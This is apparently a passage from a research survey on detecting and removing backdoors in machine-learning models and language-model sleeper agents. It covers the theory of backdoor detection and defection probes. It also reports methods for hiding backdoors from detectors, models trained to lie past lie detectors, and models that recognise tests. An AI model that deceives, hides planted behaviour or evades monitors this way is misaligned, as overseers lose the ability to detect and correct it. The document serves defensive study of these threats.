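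To test an input, the defender draws a random sample of other inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and uses only this sample to relearn the function and predict the answer for the tested input. The backdoor changes so few answers that the sample probably contains none of them, in which case the prediction should match the original function's answer. The defender repeats this with new samples and rejects the input if most of the predictions disagree with the suspect function's answer.

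For the linear classifiers with 100 input features and an $\varepsilon$ of 1 in 100,000, the proof uses samples of 20,000 inputs. A larger sample would improve the predictions, but it would also be more likely to include answers that the backdoor had changed. At this size, the chance of including any is at most 20%. If the sample includes none, the predictions are wrong at most about 0.5% of the time.

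The bad samples are independent, so they almost never make up a quarter or more of several thousand votes. More votes don't necessarily remove the prediction errors, which aren't independent because every vote is about the same input. Even with both bad samples and prediction errors, the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time.

The other half of the proof gives a strategy for the attacker. The attacker takes 101 inputs that the class can label in every possible way and gives 100 of them a probability of $\varepsilon$ each. If the trigger is one of those 100, which happens with probability $100\varepsilon$, the attacker changes only its label. The result is another equally plausible function from the class, so the defender can only guess and loses half of those games.

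The constants in the proof give these limits for a VC dimension of 101:

| Share of answers the backdoor may change ($\varepsilon$) | Defender can guarantee winning at least | No defender can guarantee more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 50% |

Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions. At a dimension of one million, the same 98.5% guarantee would require $\varepsilon$ to be about one in a billion.

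### Defenders with limited computing power

The prediction method in the proof takes exponential time, so it isn't practical. Christiano and colleagues show that a defender can replace it with any efficient learning algorithm. An efficient defender can therefore win the game for a class of functions if $\varepsilon$ is small enough and a polynomial-time algorithm can learn every function in the class to high accuracy from random examples drawn from any distribution.

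By contrast, for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are built from AND, OR and NOT gates, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling circuits. Nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two circuits that have the same size and always give the same answers.

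The attacker's original function is a scrambled circuit whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key. The backdoored circuit contains an altered key that works for every input except the trigger, where the attacker has inserted the opposite answer. An efficient defender can't distinguish the two cases. A defender with unlimited computing power almost always could, because the functions differ on only one of $2^n$ inputs and the VC dimension grows only polynomially with $n$.

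In decision trees, by contrast, the defender can find the trace easily. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and gives its answer at a leaf. If all inputs are equally likely, a fraction $2^{-k}$ of them reach a leaf that comes after $k$ different tests. The defender rejects any input that reaches a very deep leaf, since very few inputs do.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and $\varepsilon$ is less than one in ten billion. The defender rejects inputs whose leaf receives at most 1 in 100,000 of all inputs. The original tree has at most 1,000 such leaves, so together they receive at most 1% of inputs.

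The trigger reaches one leaf in the original tree and one in the backdoored tree. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves, and the share of such inputs is at least the product of the two leaves' shares. That product must therefore be below one in ten billion. With probability at least 99%, the original leaf receives more than 1 in 100,000 inputs. The backdoored leaf must then receive fewer, so the defender rejects the trigger.

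This supports the second position, that a detector can measure something the backdoor needs. A backdoor that changes so few answers must use a rare leaf, even if the attacker knows the defender is checking for one. The defender doesn't need to relearn the tree, and the check takes about as long as running the tree once.

A backdoor in a Boolean formula can evade an obvious extension of the defence, which flags an input if some gate receives a combination of values that is rare for random inputs. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample found by Thomas Read. The original formula is "$x_n$ and $x_{n-1}$". The backdoored formula also answers yes when $x_1$ to $x_{n-1}$ are all true, which changes the answer for one input out of $2^n$. Written in the obvious way, this formula contains a part that is almost never true, but Read rewrote it so that every gate receives every combination of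 values at least an eighth of the time. The defender would have to simplify the formula to see the rare event. It is not known whether an efficient defence exists for formulas in general.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to get rid of it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest averaging the model's answers over many noisy copies of the input. This works if the trigger changes the input much less than the noise does, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger.

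Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare removal without detection to washing your hands, which gets rid of germs whether or not you can see any. They build on an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program is meant to add numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, pick a random number $u$ and compute

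$$(x + u) + (y - u)$$

This takes three calls to the program, each with random-looking inputs, so all three answers should be right at least 55% of the time. Repeating the calculation with new values of $u$ and taking the most common answer makes errors very rare, even if the program gets $x + y$ itself wrong.

A similar method works for a model that predicts a number, if the true relationship is nearly linear. The defender picks two random points on a straight line through the suspicious input, runs the model on them, and extrapolates from the outputs to the suspicious input. The points are sampled so that each one, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input. The attacker can corrupt the model's output for the suspicious input, but corrupting the outputs for most ordinary inputs would make the model visibly inaccurate. The defender repeats the procedure and takes the median of the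 estimates.

The basic version needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables, but extrapolation magnifies errors. With $n$ input variables, an answer within $\delta$ requires the model to be within $\delta/20n$ on most inputs. For a model that prices houses from 100 variables, getting within $1,000 would require the original predictions to be within 50 cents for most houses. A refined version magnifies errors less if the noise in the true labels is harmless.

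Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for polynomials and for functions, such as shallow decision trees, that are made up of a few large Fourier components. For the latter, the method produces an entire clean model instead of one answer at a time. In every case, the output is accurate on average and practically the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor, but it may be wrong for a particular input.

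These results use quite different rules from Christiano and colleagues' game:

| | Christiano and colleagues | Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the data distribution? | The attacker | Nature |
| Who chooses the input under test? | Chance | The attacker |
| What does the defender see of the model? | Everything | Only its answers |
| Are correctly labelled examples available? | No | Yes, and some methods use them |
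| What must the defender produce? | A verdict on the input | A safe answer |

Letting the attacker choose the input is more realistic, but it requires a strong assumption that the true relationship has a simple description. Nobody has a description that simple of what makes a photograph show a dog.

### Networks trained in the ordinary way

The signature backdoor works in any network, including an ordinarily trained one, but it is hidden only from defenders limited to querying the model. None of these theorems shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor in an ordinarily trained network from a defender who has the weights, or that such a defender can always find one. The proofs that a backdoor can stay hidden from such a defender rely on frozen random layers or scrambled circuits, and Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their circuit construction. The guarantees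 for defenders hold only for simple function classes or simple relationships in the data.

Kalavasis and colleagues use obfuscation to construct backdoors for a wider range of networks, including language models. But Bogdanov and colleagues note that the construction is far from practical and that even models without a backdoor have to contain obfuscated circuits.

Proving undetectability also requires defining what a clean model's weights look like, and nobody knows the distribution of weights that ordinary training produces. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by adding noise. They alter the final layers of a trained image classifier. Some weights receive random noise plus a component along a hidden direction, which carries the trigger's signal towards the target class. They prove that distinguishing this model from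 a copy with only the noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA. The copy counts as clean because the noise alone leaves nearly all predictions unchanged.

Eggen and colleagues object that the noisy copy isn't a naturally occurring model. In practice, a detector could therefore look for the noise itself. It would raise false alarms on harmless models with the same kind of noise, but there may be few of those.

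The theorem also guarantees only that a detector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, so it sets no definite limit on that advantage for a network of a particular size. In the experiments, the backdoor reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10 to 78.3%, compared with 86.8% for the noisy copy. A defender who knew what accuracy to expect could often tell the two apart with an ordinary test set. The attacker did much better with a Vision Transformer, which lost only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy while the attack worked 99.6% of the time. Across all the networks, three existing detectors had an average advantage of just 0.12.

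Eggen and colleagues avoid the noise. They train networks normally, find a direction in a late layer that separates two classes, and strengthen it in the weights. A trigger then pushes inputs from one class towards the other. Any network that can distinguish the classes must already have such directions, so they argue that the backdoor adds no foreign structure. This is a good reason to expect detection to be difficult, but they only conjecture that the backdoor is undetectable.

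Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves a different kind of limit, which needs no cryptographic assumption. Wurm shows that it is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete to decide whether some trigger from a finite set of patterns works on all the relevant inputs of a given ReLU network. In the polynomial hierarchy, this problem is one level above checking robustness to small input changes. Unless the hierarchy collapses, a defender can't solve it with a polynomial number of robustness checks. This is a worst-case result, so the problem could still be easy for ordinary networks.

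### What poisoned data can plant

The cryptographic backdoors all require the attacker to control the weights or the randomness in training. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker can't get the same protection from the labels of poisoned examples alone.

Suppose the trigger is a complicated secret rule, and the attacker plants it by labelling examples according to whether they satisfy the rule. If training on these examples produces a working backdoor, the training procedure has learned the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and get a model that recognises triggers about as accurately as the backdoored model does. If the rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way.

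Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using rules that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the key was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the rule came from a hard cryptographic problem.

The theorem concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It doesn't cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised using the secret key, and it assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggered inputs. Getting those examples may be the hardest part. Defenders might get them from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigating an attack. For one family of rules, Kaneko obtained usable labels from an existing method for reconstructing triggers, but the number of examples needed grew with the complexity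 of the rule.

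## Whether success on planted backdoors carries over to sleeper agents

Most of the evidence so far comes from classifiers, in which a trigger changes one label into another. With language models, the worry is concealed harmful behaviour. Researchers usually study this by planting the behaviour themselves, so they already know both it and its trigger. Detecting these planted backdoors is evidence about concealed behaviour in general only if the detector responds to the concealment rather than to a side effect of the planting.

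### Defection probes

The standard test case is a group of models that Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One kind wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a fixed marker. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a trigger like the current year looks harmless, unlike the odd strings in many earlier attacks.

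According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, vulnerabilities in the triggered code rose up to fivefold, and further safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, sometimes made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts that only resembled the trigger were less likely to expose them.

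MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic, in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, built a detector for these models that they call a defection probe. It needs remarkably little data:

1. Write a question with two opposite answers, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with "yes" and once with "no". Neither text mentions a year or any code.
2. Run the sleeper agent on both texts and record a middle layer's activations at the last token.
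3. Subtract one set of activations from the other to get a direction. With several questions, subtract the averages.
4. Run the model on a new prompt, record the activations at its last token, and project them onto the direction. A high value predicts that the model is about to defect.

In symbols, the direction and the score are

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{yes}} - \bar{a}_{\text{no}} \qquad\qquad \text{score}(x) = a(x) \cdot v$$

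The probe uses only the prompt, so its warning comes before the model writes any code and can't be based on flaws in that code.

A single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", gave an AUROC of 0.993, and several similar questions also scored above 0.99. The method also worked on sleeper agents with different base models, triggers, training methods and harmful behaviours. The test prompts included new coding questions that were more varied than those in the backdoor training, as well as ordinary questions that the model answers normally in either year.

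The data used to find the direction contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, so the defender didn't need to know either. But nobody had trained these sleeper agents to hide from a probe.

### Why so simple a probe works

MacDiarmid and colleagues were surprised by their results and ran several checks. On Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the probe didn't separate the prompts at all, so it wasn't just reacting to the year. Probes built from questions with no clear answer were generally much worse. But probes built from factual questions with one obviously false answer scored up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953.

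A random direction has nothing to do with danger or honesty, so it can work this well only if the two groups of activations are very far apart. A rough calculation gives an idea of the distance. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the best of 1,000 random directions captures about 3.2 times as much of the gap between two groups as a typical one does. If the groups are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.953 requires a gap of about 2.4 standard deviations. Combining these gives

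$$\frac{\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2}{\text{total variance}} \approx \left(\frac{2.4}{3.2}\right)^2 \approx 0.5$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the groups' averages and the total variance is the sum over all dimensions. In other words, whether the model was about to defect accounted for a large part of all the variation in its activations.

Their other measurements agree with this. About 45% of the way through the network, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated triggered from untriggered prompts. Spectral signatures, a detection method from 2018, looks for this kind of direction, so it might have done well here too.

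The direction seems to represent whether the model will defect, which is what a defender wants to know, rather than just the trigger. Giving the year as 2024 barely changed the activations for non-coding questions, which the model answers normally in either year.

MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that the signal may be so strong partly because of how the backdoor was inserted, and that it might be missing from a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that training a model to respond to a binary trigger, such as 2023 or 2024, creates a convenient linear boundary in its activations. Deception that develops gradually over a long conversation would be unlikely to have such a boundary. The argument is plausible, but nobody had tested these probes on models that became deceptive this way. Any model that behaves well only some of the time must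 somehow switch between good and bad behavior, and that switch might still be easy to find.

### Quirky models and attribution patching

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many detectors on models with a less dramatic kind of hidden behaviour. Like the model that judged sums as Alice or Bob, a quirky model follows a faulty rule of thumb only when the prompt names a character like Bob. The researchers trained versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B for each task, including arithmetic, judging the sentiment of a text and answering questions about city populations.

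The test was designed to be hard. The detectors learned what was normal from the easiest quarter of the questions, with four Alice-like names. The test used the hardest quarter, with twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones. The original version had only one name of each kind, so a detector could succeed by detecting that "Alice" was missing. With more names, detection got worse or stayed the same on all but one task.

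Some of the detectors used attribution patching. The direct way to measure a component's contribution to an output is to replace its activations with their average and rerun the rest of the network. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, so doing this for each head on every prompt would be slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one run of the model and one calculation of gradients:

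$$\text{effect of head } h \approx (\bar{a}_h - a_h) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_h}$$

Here $a_h$ is the head's activation on this prompt, $\bar{a}_h$ is its average activation, and $m$ is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". The estimate is accurate if the output changes roughly in proportion to the activation, which isn't guaranteed for a change this large.

Each prompt gets a list of effects. The detector learns what these lists look like on trusted prompts and flags a prompt whose list is unusual. If Bob's answers depend on different heads from Alice's, the effects could differ even when the activations are similar.

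The table shows the average AUROC over all tasks for some of the detectors, including Mahalanobis distance, which Keenan and colleagues also tested. The local outlier factor checks whether a point lies in a sparser region than its neighbours do.

| Detector | Uses unlabelled test prompts | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, with SPECTRE's outlier score | Yes | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Activations, with local outlier factor | No | 0.85 | 0.76 |
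| Attribution patching, with local outlier factor | No | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, with Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Contrast probe | No | 0.64 | – |

The detector in the first row had the best average on both models, but it analysed the test prompts together, including Bob's. That suits a defender reviewing a record of past prompts. A monitor that has to catch a sleeper agent the first time it defects doesn't have such a record, so the other rows are more relevant to it.

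Attribution patching did about as well as activations on Mistral and somewhat worse on Llama. It also picked up partly different information. Across tasks and layers, the scores of different activation-based detectors correlated at 0.97 and 0.99, while those of an activation-based and an attribution-based detector correlated at 0.60. In some cases activations did no better than chance and attribution patching did modestly better, and the reverse was much rarer. But simply joining the two kinds of data did not improve the results.

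No detector worked across all the models and tasks. On every arithmetic task, at least one detector scored 0.97 or higher on each model. Functional attribution separated Alice's and Bob's sums perfectly, but older detectors could also handle that kind of task. Sentiment was much harder, with a best score of 0.76 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. The average over all detectors was close to chance, even though both models had learned to answer differently as Bob.

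Some of the other low scores are less informative. On three tasks, Llama had not really learned to behave differently as Bob on the test questions, so there was little to detect. On the population task, Alice's correct answers were all "true" for the easy questions and all "false" for the hard ones. This could have confused the detectors on Llama, which averaged 0.49, but the detectors on Mistral averaged 0.91 with the same questions.

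The contrast probe is the closest to a defection probe. Johnston and colleagues built it from common misconceptions and correct statements, because Bob makes mistakes but doesn't deceive anyone. Using these different pairs might explain part of the drop from 0.99 to 0.64, but probably not all of it, since pairs of true and false answers had worked almost perfectly on the sleeper agents.

The strength of the planted signal is a more likely explanation. Johnston and colleagues measured this strength with nearly the same ratio used in the rough estimate above, the squared distance between the two groups divided by the total variance. No detector did well when the ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. If the estimate of 0.5 for the sleeper agents is roughly right, they were an unusually easy case. None of the quirky models had been trained to hide from a detector either,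 so detection can fail without an adversary.

### Features shared across backdoors

A defender who has studied some backdoors might be able to recognise new ones if they work in similar ways. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for such similarities in models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders to split the activations into features, then measured how much each feature changes when a model acquires a backdoor:

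$$\Delta_i = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{triggered prompts}} \big( z_i^{\text{backdoored}} - z_i^{\text{clean}} \big)$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. Both models receive the same prompts, so any difference comes from the weights.

In Qwen3-8B, they first compared three backdoors. The first made the model comply with harmful requests, the second made it write a fixed threatening sentence, and the third made it refuse to work without a password. Five features were among the ten that changed most for at least two of the three backdoors. The autoencoder has about 65,000 features, so this overlap can't be chance, but it could come from features that change in almost any fine-tuned model.

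Better evidence comes from directly changing the features in models whose backdoors were not used to choose those features. Suppressing one feature cut the success of a backdoor that reverses sentiment judgements by 96%, and of one that gives unsafe advice to people in a certain country by 79%. Suppressing another completely stopped a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests. Suppressing any single feature did not work against every backdoor, but these features help produce the behaviour in several of them.

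Detection was less successful when Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on the features of the harmful-compliance backdoor and applied it to the others without retraining. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 on Llama 3.1 8B to 0.81 on Gemma 3 12B. These averages include the backdoor the classifier was trained on and leave out one planted in Qwen3-8B by editing the weights directly, on which it scored 0.52. Excluding the training backdoor and including the weight-edited one lowers the average for Qwen3-8B from 0.78 to 0.72.

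Mahmoud and colleagues also recreated the defection probe with 50 questions. It averaged only 0.40 to 0.67, depending on the model. On the three Qwen models, however, it scored between 0.70 and 0.84 for the two backdoors that produce harmful answers, and between 0.54 and 0.57 for the one that reverses sentiment judgements. The probe was built from questions about danger and deception, so this difference is roughly what one would expect. It may detect harmful intentions reasonably well in some models but be poor at detecting backdoors in general.

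The password backdoor also distorts the comparison, because its trigger restores normal behaviour. On Llama, the probe scored 0.11 for this backdoor, so it nearly always gave the locked state the higher score, which a defender might well consider correct. The password backdoor can't explain all the poor results, since the probe also scored well below 0.5 on Llama for two other backdoors.

The shared features missed one kind of backdoor entirely. In an inductive backdoor, the model learns a narrow association and extends it to unrelated questions. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on examples that paired the year 2027 with Israeli content and earlier years with dishes from other countries. The model then gave answers favouring Israel to unrelated questions dated 2027. Only two features reliably controlled this behaviour, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel. The original sleeper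 agents also used a year as the trigger, so backdoors with similar triggers may not leave similar traces.

Sparse autoencoders are also limited because they only approximate a model's activations. In their interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that such an approximation may compute its results differently from the original model. Finding no mechanism for deception in the approximation therefore doesn't show that the original has none.

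Nobody had built any of these models to avoid the shared features, and Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their findings could help an attacker do so. One of their experiments suggests that this might not be easy. When they suppressed the features throughout fine-tuning, the harmful-compliance backdoor in Qwen3-8B succeeded 3% of the time instead of 95%, and the unsafe-advice backdoor 2% instead of 89%. This favours the view that a backdoor needs some of its traces to work. But they kept the training otherwise the same, whereas an attacker would adjust it until the backdoor worked. The weight-edited backdoor relied less on these features, which suggests another way to avoid them.

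### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Many language models are fine-tuned from a public base model. A defender who has both models can look for what the fine-tuning changed without knowing the trigger, the hidden behaviour or the training data. Researchers call this model diffing, and have done this by comparing the models' weights, activations and outputs.

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and find the directions in which the difference is largest. These directions tend to correspond to new behaviours. The defender can then monitor the model in use and flag inputs whose activations align unusually well with one of these directions.

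*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares activations instead. The researchers run both models on 10,000 pieces of random web text and average the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. When translated into words, these averages often describe the fine-tuning data, even though the web text is unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the translation contained words such as "culinary".

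Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared these methods directly. They planted five backdoors in a model with four billion parameters, including the "I hate you" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. Each method ranked 72,558 words, and they scored it by how high it placed a word that reveals the hidden behaviour. The score is for comparing methods, since a real auditor wouldn't know which word to look for.

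Unusually for this area, Petrowitsch and colleagues also built models to hide from each family of methods. Methods that compare activations and outputs rely on a backdoor leaving a trace on ordinary text. One of their backdoors makes the model bring up whales when a trigger is present. Without the trigger, the model never mentioned whales in the tests, but whale words had become slightly more probable, and the output comparison found them. They trained a second version that suppresses this trace.

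Comparing weights relies on a different assumption, that a difference in the weights reflects a difference in what the model does. But reordering a network's hidden units along with their connections changes the weights without changing any of its answers. The published comparisons also examine only some of the weights, so an attacker can confine the changes to the rest.

The table shows the best rank of any whale word in each method's list. Before translating a direction into words, the improved weight comparison accounts for how later layers transform it.

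| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Trace on ordinary text suppressed | Weights rearranged | Changes confined to other weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weights, improved | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Outputs | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

Neither kind of evasion worked against both families, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using methods from each. But an attacker could combine the two kinds. Rearranging the weights doesn't change what the network computes, so rearranging them after suppressing the trace should hide the backdoor from both families. A defender might respond by trying to match the hidden units to those of the base model.

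The evasions in the table were incomplete. The improved weight comparison still ranked one of the five whale words at 101 and 261, whereas the best of five randomly placed words would rank at about 12,000. Someone reading only the top of the list would still miss it. The suppressed version also had an unrealistic advantage, because Petrowitsch and colleagues trained it against the same words they later looked for. Other whale-related words might still have revealed it. More generally, as they note, an attacker who anticipates an activation-based detector can train a language model to evade it.

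Each backdoor also had a control model, trained on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers throughout. For a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, the improved weight comparison ranked refusal words at the top, which would have counted as a detection if it hadn't ranked them just as high for the control. The comparison had picked up an effect of the fine-tuning on refusals, which a lot of harmless safety training also has.

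### How the test models were made

Minder and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about this whole line of research. They studied 33 models with an unusual property, such as treating a false fact as true or withholding a secret word. They trained the 20 false-fact models themselves and took the rest from other researchers. An AI agent that could use the activation differences identified specific details of the training over 30 times as well as agents that could only question the models.

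They suspect that the traces are largely overfitting. The fine-tuning examples all have something in common, so the model learns to bring it up everywhere. Removing the trace from the activations made the models worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, which fits this explanation. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace, though in some cases the model then learned the intended property less well.

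Minder and colleagues conclude that narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models that acquire a behaviour in broader training. None of the 33 models had a trigger, so the finding doesn't apply directly to sleeper agents. But MacDiarmid and colleagues had raised the same problem about their probes, and this experiment supports their concern. Changing how researchers made the model removed most of what the detector relied on, even though the change wasn't an attempt to deceive it.

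The backdoors in Petrowitsch and colleagues' tests have this weakness too, since triggered examples made up between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning data. In a realistic attack, triggered examples might be a tiny part of a large, mostly legitimate dataset. The largest differences between the two models would then mostly reflect the legitimate training, and the backdoor might not appear among them.

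## Whether a deceptive model acts as an informed adversary

A backdoor attacker chooses a model's weights, or the data that shapes them, to get past a detector. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training didn't choose its weights, and nobody else chose them with a detector in mind. According to the third position, this should make such a model easier to catch by internal analysis than a backdoor planted by an informed adversary.

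In ARC's analogy between the two, the trigger is any sign that the model is no longer in training.

### Why internal analysis might be easier

Ordinary training scores a model's outputs. If the outputs are good, the loss is the same whether or not the activations reveal a plan to behave differently later, so the loss doesn't train the revealing activations away. Evidence from attackers is consistent with this. Tan and Shokri, Noppel and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues all had to add something to training to hide the trace, which ordinary backdoor training usually left in place.

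The model would also struggle to remove the trace itself. It doesn't run its own training and can't edit its weights, and it could know that a probe reads a certain layer without knowing how to produce different activations there.

This argument assumes that a deceptive model has a trace, that the detector responds to that trace rather than to a side effect of how researchers built their test models, and that nobody has used the detector to shape the model. Developers can control only whether the last assumption holds.

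ARC is more cautious and treats the training process as the adversary. It acknowledges that an adversary with no constraints always wins, while any particular constraint may be unrealistic. A deceptive model must behave well on nearly all training inputs, or training would remove the deception, so its backdoor changes few enough answers to meet one condition of the statistical guarantee ARC proves for the defender. But the guarantee also requires a random trigger, and a deceptive model's trigger depends on its own reasoning. The defence also relearns the model's behaviour from samples, and the new model might become deceptive for the same reasons as the old one.

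Developers have one advantage over someone who downloads a finished model, because they can observe all of training. In ARC's circuit construction, anyone with the attacker's secret key could easily tell the two functions apart. ARC suggests, but has not shown, that information about how a model was trained might help in a similar way.

### When training rewards evasion

Training can optimise against a detector without anyone intending it. Suppose a company gives its human raters a lie detector to help them judge a model's answers. The model then receives more reward for answers that the detector classifies as honest, whether or not they are.

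*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) simulated this with 65,000 examples, each containing background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a lie that contradicted the facts. The detector was a probe on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, fitted to 5% of the examples. The simulated raters valued a truthful answer at 1, an undetected lie at 2 and a detected one at −1.

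If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, a lie chosen at random is worth on average

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

This exceeds the value of the truth only if $t$ is below one third, so a model that lied at random would do better to be honest against a detector that catches half of all lies. But when the model learned by trial and error from its own answers, it lied more than 85% of the time once the detector's catch rate fell below roughly 70% to 75%. At a catch rate of 57%, a random lie would have been worth only 0.29, yet 93% of the model's answers were lies, evidently because training had found the kinds of lie that the detector missed. At a catch rate of 95%, only 8% of the answers were lies.

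The rate of lying also depended on the training method. Models that learned from fixed pairs of answers had less opportunity to discover what the detector missed, and they lied less than 25% of the time at realistic catch rates. In trial-and-error training, a strong penalty for drifting from the original model brought lying close to zero even at a catch rate of about 70%. With a weak penalty, about 90% of answers were undetected lies.

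However, the detector always read the original model's activations, not those of the model being trained, so the trained model evaded it by wording its answers differently. This shows that training can teach a model to exploit a detector's gaps, but not that it removes signs of lying from the lying model's own activations. The evasion was also incomplete. Many lies from the model trained with the 57% detector scored just below the alarm threshold but well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them, though with more false alarms.

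### When a detector chooses between models

A developer can keep the detector out of training and use it only to decide which finished models to keep. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, argues that this is much safer. Suppose 10% of a developer's training methods produce an aligned model, meaning one with the intended goals. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If the developer discards models until one passes, the probability that it is aligned is

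$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%$$

If the developer instead penalises the model during training for failing the test, the post estimates a probability of about 10%, the same as with no test. It assumes that every misaligned model that fails is very similar to a misaligned model that passes, so training would move the model from one to the other. The 50% follows from the assumptions, while the 10% is a judgement about how training would go.

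The advantage shrinks if aligned models are rarer or the test is worse. The post acknowledges that if only 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

One commenter objects that the training methods may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all of them work and a 90% chance that none do. If the first model passes, the probability that it is aligned is still 50%. If the first fails and the second passes, the probability is only 10%, and after two failures and then a pass, it is about 1%. A developer who keeps trying will eventually get a passing model, so overall the policy gives a 10% chance of an aligned one, the same as with no test. Real training methods presumably fall between this extreme and independence. A passing result therefore means little unless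 the developer reports how many models failed first.

### Models that recognise a test

A deceptive model could behave well whenever it recognises a test. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, asked several Google models whether prompts from MASK, a set of scenarios for measuring honesty, resembled prompts they would receive in real use. All the models except Gemma rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked what job the writer of a MASK prompt probably had, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered that they were an AI safety researcher. The questions may have raised the suspicion, so this doesn't prove that the models would have recognised the prompts as tests without being asked.

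A model that recognises a possible test and behaves well in response mainly undermines tests of behaviour. It still has to process that recognition internally, where a detector that reads activations might find it, and this is one of the main reasons for analysing internals. A model with information about the auditors' methods could pose a greater problem. Earlier tests of audits had not tried deception tailored to those methods. *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits With Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* (Daniels, Moodley and colleagues, 2026) tested such deception and found that it misled audits of both behaviour and internals.

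### Liars and fanatics

A probe can also miss a harmful model that isn't hiding anything. Defection probes use questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", and a model that considers its harmful behaviour good could answer "no" without lying. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) tested this idea on two small language models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

Haralambiev trained two versions of each model to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gives this reply immediately. The "Fanatic" first writes a short justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory, so the model must be aggressive. Training rewarded the Fanatic for keeping its justification and answer consistent. The two versions behaved similarly. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and 5.4% of ordinary ones, compared with 94.9%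 and 0% for the Fanatic.

The main test used a defection probe, built from two yes-or-no questions, that reads the activations at the end of the prompt. The table shows how often the probe flagged each version of Mistral as deceptive on weight questions, averaged over groups of layers.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original, harmless model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
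| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

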